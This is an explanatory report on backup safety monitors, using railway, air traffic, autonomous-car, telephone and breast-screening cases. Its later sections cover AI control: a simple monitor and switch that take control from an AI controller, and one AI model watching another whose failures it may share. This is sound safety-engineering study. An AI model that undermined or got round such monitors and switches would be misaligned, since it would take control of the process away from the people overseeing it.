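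Finally, the watcher needs to be free of other duties. A night porter who is also the fire watch will stop patrolling to attend to the front desk when a guest arrives. The patrol log can show whether the rounds took place. If every entry is exactly on the hour in the same handwriting and ink, somebody may have filled it in at the end of the shift.

### A train with two systems out of use

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train bound for London Paddington passed two caution signals and then a red one at Southall, in west London. It hit a freight train crossing its path, and seven people died.

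The train carried two systems to back up the driver, and neither was in use. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal that isn't clear, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button. Staff had isolated the AWS in the leading cab because of a fault. The second system, Automatic Train Protection, brakes a train that is going too fast to stop at a red signal, but nobody had switched it on.

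Authorisation was the first step to fail. The railway's rules did not prevent a train from staying in service with its AWS isolated, so a long journey at high speed could go ahead without anyone deciding that the risk was acceptable. A court later fined the operator, Great Western Trains, £1.5 million for having no system to prevent such journeys. There were also no compensating measures, such as a second qualified person in the cab to call out the signals.

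From April 1978, British Railways barred trains fitted with the Automatic Warning System (AWS) from entering service with it isolated, although on its Southern Region the rule covered only locomotives. By March 1980, one division of that region had extended the rule to its multiple-unit trains and required a seal on the isolating cock. The seal held the cock in the working position and made an outage visible to the next person in the cab. A driver who found the cock isolated and unsealed had to return it to the working position and report it.

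A working AWS would have sounded the horn at both caution signals. It might not have prevented the collision, because a driver can cancel the warning out of habit and carry on. Automatic Train Protection would almost certainly have stopped the train, since it doesn't depend on the driver's response. John Uff, who led the public inquiry, put the driver's failure to respond to the signals first among the causes.

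### A controller who didn't know what he had lost

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The primary monitor was a single controller in Zurich, who was responsible for both aircraft. A second monitor, the short-term conflict alert, normally warned him when two aircraft were on course to pass too close. That night technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the radar system, and the work disabled the visual part of the alert.

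The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| About 21:10 | A system manager briefs the two controllers on the work but doesn't explain the effects of disconnecting a radar computer | Telling people |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest | Compensating measures |
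| 21:18 | The visual conflict alert is no longer available | |
| After 21:23 | Technicians have switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres | Protecting what remains |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the Karlsruhe centre, whose controllers then try eleven times to phone Zurich | Telling people |
| 21:34:37 | The lines come back, but nobody tells the controller | Restoring |
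| 21:35:00 | The audible part of Zurich's own alert sounds, and nobody in the room hears it | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | |

The process for authorising the work also failed. The controller had taken over some of the night supervisor's duties, including deciding whether technical work could go ahead, but he had no training as a supervisor. Like most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed, he didn't fully know which functions the reduced radar mode removed. He refused the first request to switch off the telephone lines because he needed them. A few minutes later, a manager who was about to go off shift asked again, and the controller agreed after the manager assured him that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that a standby telephone system was available.

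The lines came back within about 15 minutes, so the end time was the only step that worked. But the standby system failed when the controller tried to call Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus. The call took up time he would otherwise have had to watch the other aircraft. Testing the standby system before the lines went off would probably have revealed the fault.

Zurich's manual required someone to warn the neighbouring centres that its telephone lines were off, but didn't assign the task to anyone. Karlsruhe's alert was therefore an uncredited second monitor. It detected the hazard 128 seconds before the collision, but Karlsruhe had no working line to the controller who could act. After the lines came back, three calls from Karlsruhe went unanswered. The BFU thinks the controller very probably ignored them because nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

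The company had assigned an extra controller and an extra system manager to the technical team that night, but nobody told the controller on duty. A compensating measure doesn't protect a user who doesn't know about it. The BFU concludes that at least one more controller should have been working at his position. According to Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss company later used three controllers for the job he had been doing alone.

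The BFU states firmly that the missing backup, a visual alert, would have appeared on both of the controller's screens and drawn his attention to the two aircraft. He could then have separated them with one prompt instruction, early enough that the aircraft's own collision avoidance systems would not have issued any advice. Instead, he noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend, while those systems were advising the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

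Even so, the BFU doesn't list the lost alert among the causes in its summary. It names the controller's late reaction, the Tupolev crew's descent against their system's advice, inconsistent rules for using such systems, and the company's night staffing. It says the technical work need not have made the airspace less safe if people had put other protections in place of the lost functions. That supports the procedure's main assumption that careful people can often manage an outage.

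On another night, the airborne systems might not have been working. Each aircraft carried only one, and the BFU notes that the rules let an aircraft fly for up to ten days with it broken. The airline decides whether to fly without it, and the control centre decides on outages of its own equipment, so the two outages can coincide without either organisation knowing.

### An outage with no end

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its automated system was driving, because the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other. Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to take over when necessary.

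The operator was the primary monitor, and the Volvo's automatic braking was a second monitor, which Uber had taken out of service indefinitely. Avoiding interference was a legitimate reason for an outage, but the outage left the operator to make up for the missing equipment. In 2017 Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip and that Uber supervised its operators poorly.

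The compensating measure was inadequate because it relied on the operator, who was already the primary monitor. Asking her to be more careful could not replace a device meant to act when she was not careful enough. The missing end time also mattered, because having to renew the outage every few months would have given somebody an occasion to ask whether one person was still enough once the second had gone.

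Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path correctly. To estimate what the Volvo's own braking system would have done, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the encounter for the investigation. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The results are strong evidence that the braking would have helped on that road, although they come from the manufacturer. They don't show how often it would succeed in other situations, because all 20 runs were versions of one event.

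The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It did not name the disabled braking as the probable cause. Uber afterwards changed its cars so that the Volvo's braking stayed active during automated driving, so the interference that had justified the outage was a problem that engineers could solve. (Outages peculiar to AI monitors come later.)

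### A backup that hid the failure

In the New York telephone failure of 17 September 1991, the backup worked, and nobody noticed for more than six hours that the main supply had failed. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026), an engineering blog post, reconstructs the events from AT&T's statements, press reports and other documents.

AT&T had agreed to take its Manhattan switching centre off the public electricity supply when demand was high. At 10:10 that morning, a supervisor switched the building to its own generators. A voltage spike tripped a badly adjusted protective relay, shutting down the rectifiers in one power room. These rectifiers converted alternating current into the direct current that the telephone equipment needed. Batteries took over at once, and every call went through as usual until the batteries ran out at about 4:40 in the afternoon.

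Air traffic controllers for Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark airports then lost radar feeds, their main radios and the links for handing over flights. All of the aviation authority's main and backup landlines in the area ran through equipment powered from that one room. Airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

Several alarms should have brought somebody to the room much earlier. A warning lamp had burned out. A second alarm circuit was missing a metal strap, and nobody had checked the circuit since June 1990. A bell rang, but a clamp made it too quiet to hear. Nobody had authorised or announced any of these outages, and the clamp was in effect a bypass with no end time.

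Staff failed to confirm that the remaining channels worked. Testing the alarms before the transfer would have revealed the dead lamp, the open circuit and the muffled bell. After the transfer, a look inside the power room would have been enough, because a local alarm was showing there, according to AT&T, but nobody walked through until the evening shift. The batteries lasted six and a half hours, so a visit every two hours would have found the failure with at least four and a half hours of power left.

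Batteries like these give people time to make a repair, but only if somebody knows it is needed. Running on a backup means the main supply is out, so it should start a timer and raise its own alarm. Horn explains that the alarm wire carried current only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power room. A safer circuit would have carried current all the time and sounded the alarm when the current stopped, which would have exposed the missing strap on the first day.

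Horn reports no finding, from AT&T or the federal investigation, that the batteries were defective. The reported findings also don't establish that fixing any one alarm would have prevented the failure, because someone would still have had to respond and restart the rectifiers in time.

### Outages that end without harm

Investigators study outages that ended badly. They seldom count those in which staff tested the switch and signed the log, or those in which staff skipped many of the steps without harm. The BFU found that Zurich's managers had tolerated a lone controller at night for years, which implies that many such nights passed without a collision.

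The four cases therefore can't show how dangerous it is to omit a step. People omitted at least one step in each case, but they may also do so in most outages. If omissions made no difference to safety and people omitted a step in 90% of all outages, four accidents chosen at random would all involve an omission about 66% of the time. If people did so in only 20% of outages, this would happen 0.16% of the time, and the four cases would suggest that omissions do add risk. Accident reports don't record how often people omit a step across all outages.

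Accident investigations can show how an omission leads to harm. At Überlingen, investigators found that a warning from Karlsruhe could not get through because the telephone line was switched off. That finding holds however often similar outages cause no harm.

Accidents are too rare to count, but a site can collect the missing numbers itself by recording the result of each step of the procedure. The test before an outage shows whether the remaining channel works. Staff can also ask the next shift whether they know the alarm is off, and check the work schedule to see whether another crew is due at the same equipment. Suppose the test finds a dead channel in 2 of 200 outages. Without the test, about 1 outage in 100 would have started with no working monitor.

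## AI as a second monitor beside people

An AI monitor beside a person may catch some hazards the person misses, and it may also change how many they miss. Its scores or warnings can arrive while the person is still deciding, so it often affects what they see. The tank's high-level switch doesn't affect what the operator sees until its alarm sounds.

Breast screening provides the best evidence on both effects. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, called interval cancers, give a rough count of the misses, though the count is too high because some of them were not yet visible at the screening.

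### Four ways to pair a person with an AI

| Arrangement | How it changes the dependence between them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reads independently, and the person judges without seeing its result | Neither influences the other, but both may miss the same hard cases | ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study |
| The AI prompts the person before judgement | A correct prompt can prevent a miss, and false reassurance can cause one | Risk scores in MASAI, a Swedish trial |
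| The AI checks the person's judgement afterwards | The first judgement can be independent, but the person may reject the check, or count on it and look less carefully | The "safety net" in PRAIM, a German study |
| The AI selects which cases get a second human | When the AI misses a hazard, one fewer person looks for it | Triage in MASAI |

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. People at the meeting still decided whether to recall the woman, so a flag from the AI alone led to a recall only if they agreed with it.

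The risk that people will repeat an AI's misses is greatest when they see its output before making their own judgement. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) is a theoretical paper on whether safety engineers who start from an AI-generated hazard analysis will think of more hazards or become anchored to the AI's framing. In its model, AI output weakens human reasoning through four mechanisms whose effects multiply. This is a reason to test an arrangement before relying on it, but a model can't show how strong the effects are in practice.

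Using an AI as a second check avoids anchoring only if the person commits to a judgement before seeing its output. If the software lets radiologists open the AI's marks at any time, busy ones may start with them, and the marks then influence the reading they were meant to check.

### Radpour's argument for an imperfect AI

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI too inaccurate to work alone can still make people safer. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. Its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as the only monitor. People miss hazards through tiredness, tunnel vision and habit, which do not affect a language model, so he expects people and models to miss different hazards.

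In his main example, a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%. He multiplies their miss rates, 20% and 30%, to get a joint miss rate of 6%. This assumes that the AI does as well on the hazards the person misses as on all the others. If the AI misses 60% of the hazards the person misses, the joint miss rate is 12%. The table follows 100 hazards, of which the AI misses 30 in every row.

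| How the misses overlap | AI's misses among the person's 20 misses | AI's misses among the person's 80 catches | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if the person ignores half of the AI's useful warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6 | 24 | 6% | 13% |
| AI misses 60% of what the person misses | 12 | 18 | 12% | 16% |
| AI misses all that the person misses | 20 | 10 | 20% | 20% |

The last column is there because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Radpour acknowledges this, and he calls correlated errors, which arise when people defer to a wrong AI, the most dangerous case. But his calculations leave out both unheeded warnings and deference. He also says, without offering measurements, that an advisory AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. Even if he is right, people also miss hazards for other reasons. If a photograph of a laboratory bench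 doesn't show that a container isn't earthed, an alert chemist and an AI checking the photograph will both miss the hazard.

Radpour's general point still holds. With a c of 60%, an AI that would fail the 70% test still catches 40% of what the person misses, so a pass mark for the AI alone is a poor guide to its value as a second monitor. We can't know how much safer the pair is until somebody measures c. Radpour also understates the harm of false alarms by treating them only as friction. An AI that warns too often can lose people's trust, as aircraft vibration gauges had before the Kegworth crash.

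### What the meta-analysis supports

Radpour cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) to support the idea that the pair should outperform the person alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. A positive figure means the combination did better.

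| The combination compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row supports Radpour's claim as he words it. His scenarios make a stronger claim, because in each of them the pair beats both of its members. The third row supports this for the two scenarios in which the person is the better monitor. In the other scenario, a tired person on a night shift catches 50% of hazards, the AI catches 70%, and his multiplication gives 85% for the pair. But in the experiments in which the AI was better, the pair did worse on average than the AI alone, so a result between 50% and 70% would be more typical.

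One experiment in the meta-analysis shows both patterns. When people sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A medical trial fits the first pattern. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors, that doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

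These results apply only partly to a second monitor, because in over 95% of the combinations a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. If either monitor can sound the alarm, the person can't overrule a correct alarm from the AI, but there are more false alarms. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are old.

A site that will keep its human monitor regardless should ask whether the person and the AI together perform better than the person alone. A site that is considering whether it needs the person should also compare the pair with the AI alone.

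*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found tentative evidence that results were better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Most people who monitor for hazards get little such feedback on their misses, because when both monitors miss a hazard, often nobody finds out.

### MASAI: an AI in place of most second readings

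The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
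3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious places on the image, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
4. Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial kept two human readers alongside the AI only for the 7% of women with the highest scores. The other 93% or so had one human reader and the AI.

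In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and added the interval cancers to the count. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that the screening found.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
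| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence because the women were randomly assigned to groups.

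The trial showed that AI support was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists on interval cancers, as the researchers had set out to show, but it didn't establish that AI support was better. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the 12% difference as something that the AI achieved, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

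The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the following two years. If all 76 would otherwise have become interval cancers, the reduction would have been much larger. The next screening round would probably have caught some of the extra cancers, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is evidence against harmless cancers being the main explanation. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

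The design also makes the remaining human reading depend on the AI. The researchers deliberately showed the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This works well while the scores are right. But when the AI gives a cancer a score of 3, only one radiologist reads the image, with no marks on it and a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely. All three protections fail because of one wrong score, just as the three gauge alarms on Tank 912 failed when the gauge stuck.

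Overall, the benefit evidently outweighed this weakness in the trial, but the dependence could still matter for invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram. It was the only main type that AI-supported reading found less often, with 31 cases against 40. A difference that small could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not find low AI scores for this type. Still, a programme that uses the design should count these cancers separately.

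The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, so they did not follow the AI's high scores blindly. The trial can't show how often low scores reassured them too easily, because it had no group in which radiologists read alone without seeing the scores.

### PRAIM: an AI added to two readers

The German PRAIM study kept both human readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI prompted radiologists before they read the examinations by tagging more than half of them as normal. It also provided a safety net after a reading. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the AI displayed a warning that showed where to look, which the radiologist could accept or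 reject.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net produced these numbers.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

That is one cancer for every 11 warnings, and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. For comparison, the tank alarm in the earlier example stopped at least 1,100 safe deliveries for each overfill it prevented. A rejected warning also typically takes only a minute or two of a radiologist's time.

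Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the AI. Some might have been found anyway, because the warning appeared when one radiologist saw nothing, and the other may already have been suspicious. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were for real cancers. Following up the women in those cases would show how often a person overrules a correct second monitor, the figure missing from Radpour's table.

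After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not increase. But radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for those tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which gave the AI group a larger share of easier cases. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The result held when the researchers tested the adjustment in several ways, but it deserves less confidence than a result from a randomised trial.

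They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, so reading those examinations seems to have added little. But radiologists who could see the tag may have looked less carefully than they would have without it, in which case 20 understates what a human reading can add.

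In ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI read independently, the gain was smaller: the AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The studies used different software in different programmes, so comparing them shows little about which arrangement is better. The comparison is still a reason not to treat independence as the goal, because a prompt that makes the two monitors more alike can lower the joint miss rate if the prompt is usually right.

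### How far the misses overlap

The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* comes close to measuring c directly. It reports how often a commercial AI gave its top score to screen-detected cancers and to interval cancers.

| Version of the AI | Top score among cancers found at screening | Top score among interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
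| 1.7, the older | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| 2.1, the newer | 93.5% | 44.5% |

If a top score counts as a catch, the newer version misses 6.5% of the cancers radiologists find and 55.5% of those they miss, so multiplying the overall miss rates would badly underestimate how often both miss a cancer. The true c is lower than 55.5%, because some of the interval cancers could not have been seen by any monitor at the time of screening. But Eisemann and colleagues cite studies in which AI detected only 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that were, in retrospect, visible or suspected on the earlier images, which would put c between 60% and 80%.

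The upgrade halved the AI's misses among cancers that radiologists were already finding, but had no effect on its misses among those the radiologists overlooked. A buyer comparing overall accuracy would have seen a clear improvement, even though the newer version would have been no better as a second monitor.

A second human isn't independent of the first either. Lång (2023), an earlier report on MASAI, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people. Combined with the results from the MASAI control group, this implies that a single radiologist would find about 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women and miss 2.2, and that a second radiologist would miss 1.76 of those, which makes c about 80%. The figures come from different populations, and the AI gives its top score to about a tenth of all women, nearly all of them healthy, so that score is a much looser test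 than a radiologist's suspicion. Even so, the figures suggest why replacing a second human with an AI might not increase the number of missed cancers. Two radiologists trained in the same way may miss more of the same cancers than a radiologist and an AI would.

### Complacency, and a second person on watch

Automation complacency means checking less carefully because a machine is also checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. In a related mistake, the commission error, a person follows the machine when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

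For a second monitor, the omission error matters most. In the middle row of Radpour's example, the AI misses 30 hazards in 100 and the person misses 12 of those 30. If the person comes to rely on the AI and misses 20 of the 30 instead, the joint miss rate is back at 20%, and the AI has added nothing. It would still look useful, because the person would see it catch 70 hazards in 100.

Laboratory experiments show that an automated aid can lead people to miss events. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes one by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. *Automation*, a report on a similar comparison, presented the same events to people with and without an aid and concluded that having the aid caused omission errors. On events where the aid worked properly,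 people with it responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without it.

The aid helped by five percentage points when it worked and did harm when it failed, so its net effect depends on how often it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that people's response rate drops by 40 percentage points for events the aid misses. The aid then does more harm than good once it misses more than about 11% of events. An AI with a 30% miss rate, like Radpour's, would be well above that threshold if people relied on it as heavily.

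In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to indicate (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). If a person alone missed 40% of such events and two people missed them independently, a crew would miss only 16%, but the experiment found no such benefit. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because trained people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to question when the automation fails to indicate an event.

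This experiment is the more direct test of Sagan's social shirking, the tendency of guards to leave the work to colleagues. The result is consistent with shirking, but also with the simpler explanation that both crew members relied on the same automation and were both misled when it raised no alert, as they would be by a faulty shared sensor. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and finding no difference between crews and individuals doesn't prove that none exists. Under either explanation, a second person who watches the same AI screen deserves almost no credit in the safety argument until the pair has been tested. Giving that person a different view of the hazard, or having them judge before they see the screen, removes the shared cause of error.

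### Newer evidence that people miss more

Recent studies find the same problem with AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people's judgements with and without a model's help, and found that their errors were more like the model's when they had help. In this report's terms, assistance raised c. The study also tested methods of combining human and model judgements, but none could reliably identify when to trust the human over the model.

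Sánchez reviews experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez rates this evidence as weak because each finding comes from a single study or a design with known limits. The evidence shows that the effect occurs, but its size in ordinary work is still unclear.

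PRAIM's published counts allow a rough, large-scale check for complacency. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, readers found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 in the comparison group. Complacency would produce such a gap, since at least one reader of each examination in the AI group used software that showed the tag. But the rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, so chance could almost account for the gap. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the AI, and may have kept the odd-looking ones for their usual software. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning, but normal images may take less time to read anyway.

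None of this means that an AI makes people worse overall. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, an AI pointed out suspicious growths in the bowel while the doctor was examining it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with the AI and in 40.4% without it. Any complacency was smaller than the benefit. (What happens when people who are used to an AI have to work without it comes later.)

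A trial that reports only the average detection rate can conceal the harm an AI does, because it mixes the cases in which the AI helped people with those in which it misled them. To find out whether the AI makes people miss more, a study has to look separately at the hazards the AI misses and compare how often people miss them with and without the AI.

### The same questions at a swimming pool

At a pool, the lifeguard is the primary monitor, and a camera system designed to detect a motionless body underwater can serve as the second. If the system alerts the lifeguard directly, it is closest to PRAIM's safety net, but both monitor the pool at the same time. A late alarm counts as a miss because a drowning swimmer, unlike a mammogram, can't wait for a second look.

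Lifeguards and underwater cameras have some different weaknesses. Unlike a camera, a lifeguard gets tired or turns to speak to a child. But cloudy water or a crowded pool can hide a swimmer from both. A system that waits for a body to stop moving also raises no alarm while someone is still struggling, which is when an attentive lifeguard can help most. A supplier's detection rate from an empty pool with clear water therefore provides little information about c.

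A pool can measure c by staging incidents with a dummy. Before the first one, its managers should decide how many seconds an alarm can take and still count, based on how long a rescue takes. Suppose they stage 60 incidents at ordinary busy times, before the alarm is made audible to the lifeguards, and somebody else records whether it would have sounded. The lifeguards respond too late to 20 incidents, and the camera misses 8 of those 20. The estimate of c is therefore 40%, with a 95% upper bound of about 61%. On these figures, the camera would cut missed incidents from 20 in 60 to 8 in 60, if the lifeguards watch as carefully as before.

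Testing that condition requires a second set of drills some months after the alarm goes live. The camera's alarm should stay silent for the dummy, as it would for a swimmer it failed to detect, and an extra lifeguard who knows about the drill should watch the real swimmers. If the other lifeguards now respond too late to 30 of 60 incidents, up from 20, they have probably begun to wait for the alarm. The managers could then shorten each lifeguard's turn on watch or run more drills without the alarm, and repeat the test to see whether late responses decrease.

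## AI as a second monitor beside automated systems

A lifeguard can look again when the pool's camera raises an alarm. Many automated systems run without close human supervision, so their designers have to decide in advance what happens when one machine raises an alarm and another doesn't. In such a system, AI can monitor the process alongside a conventional safety device, control the process while a simple device monitors it, or monitor another AI.

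| Pairing | Credited part | What both parts may share | What a regulator would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI anomaly detector beside a conventional safety device | The conventional device | Sensors, data network, the operator who responds | Can the detector block or delay the device? |
| Simple monitor beside an AI controller | The monitor, the switch and a simple backup controller | Sensors, valves, computer, assumptions about the process | Can the backup recover from every state in which it might take over? |
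| AI model watching another AI | Often unclear | Training data, base model, tools, the text both read | How many of the watched system's failures does the monitor also miss? |

The questions in the last column apply two concerns that nuclear regulators have already raised. *Considerations for Developing AI Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), starts from existing principles of safety engineering. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it discusses managing an AI system by the consequences of its failure and by how much it can do on its own. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so a site can't claim to comply with it. To prepare for future safety reviews, the NRC also held a workshop on how existing rules apply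 to AI, described in its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

### An AI detector beside a conventional safety device

An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and reports departures from it. At the petrol tank it might work like this.

1. Engineers collect records of past deliveries, including pumping rates, valve positions and levels.
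2. They train a model to predict each level reading from the readings before it.
3. During a delivery, the detector compares each prediction with the actual reading.
4. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it sounds an alarm.

Such a detector could notice a frozen gauge within minutes, because pumping should raise the level. It may also catch problems that nobody thought to describe, which a high-level switch can't do. But it treats whatever is in the records it was trained on as normal. Tank 912's gauge stuck so often that a detector trained on that autumn's deliveries might have learned that a flat reading is normal.

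Even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent alarms when a detector runs continuously. A detector that makes one comparison a minute makes 525,600 a year. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, the operator gets about ten a week. Cutting that to one a month means lowering the rate to about 0.002%, which requires a higher threshold, and the detector will then miss smaller departures.

The high-level switch remains the credited protection, and the safety argument still holds if the detector fails. This is the easiest of the three pairings to justify, provided the detector can't interfere with the switch. A one-way data link to the detector would ensure that. If the detector can stop deliveries itself, the site has to account for the accidents that false stops might cause, as it would for any other automatic alarm.

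The detector and the operator both rely on the gauge, so if it drifts slowly and reads low, both may classify the delivery as ordinary. The switch has its own sensor and isn't affected.

A site may later want to credit the detector, perhaps to justify a longer outage of the switch. To claim at 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of overfills, the site would need 299 realistic overfills without a miss, and would have to start the count again after retraining the model.

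### A simple monitor beside an AI controller

In the second pairing, the simpler machine monitors the AI as it performs the task. The American computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this design in the 1990s and called it Simplex. Engineers now use the broader term "runtime assurance" for checking a complex system while it runs, when they cannot prove beforehand that it will always behave safely.

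1. The AI controller runs the process, here by choosing how fast to fill the tank.
2. A simple monitor repeatedly checks whether a simple backup controller could still prevent an overfill.
3. Before the answer becomes no, a switch takes control away from the AI, and the backup closes the valve.

The monitor doesn't need to understand the AI's decisions. At the tank its whole rule could be to switch when

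level + fastest rise × (time between checks + time to close the valve) + gauge error ≥ overflow level

If the level can rise by 3 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks once a minute and the valve takes four minutes to close, the level can rise for five minutes, or 15 centimetres, before the valve closes. The gauge may also be wrong by 5 centimetres, so the margin is 20 centimetres. An engineer can verify this calculation by hand, however complicated the AI is.

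The proof is valid only while its assumptions are true. If the site later fits pumps that raise the level by 6 centimetres a minute, the margin has to be 35 centimetres. With the old setting, the tank could overflow even if every component worked as designed.

By the definitions used for the tank, the simple monitor is the primary monitor here. The safety argument depends on this monitor, the switch and the backup controller, not on the AI behaving well. But the AI still affects the risk through how often it forces the backup to take over. If the backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers, the site can expect an overfill about once in 1,000 years with one takeover a year, but about once every 2.7 years with one a day. The site should therefore limit how often takeovers may occur and investigate when the AI exceeds that limit. It also needs a rule for when to return control, because an AI that gets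 control back immediately may move the system towards the boundary again.

A regulator would want the single-failure test applied to the AI and the monitor together. If they share a gauge or a valve, one failure can defeat both, so the monitor needs its own sensor and its own means of stopping the flow.

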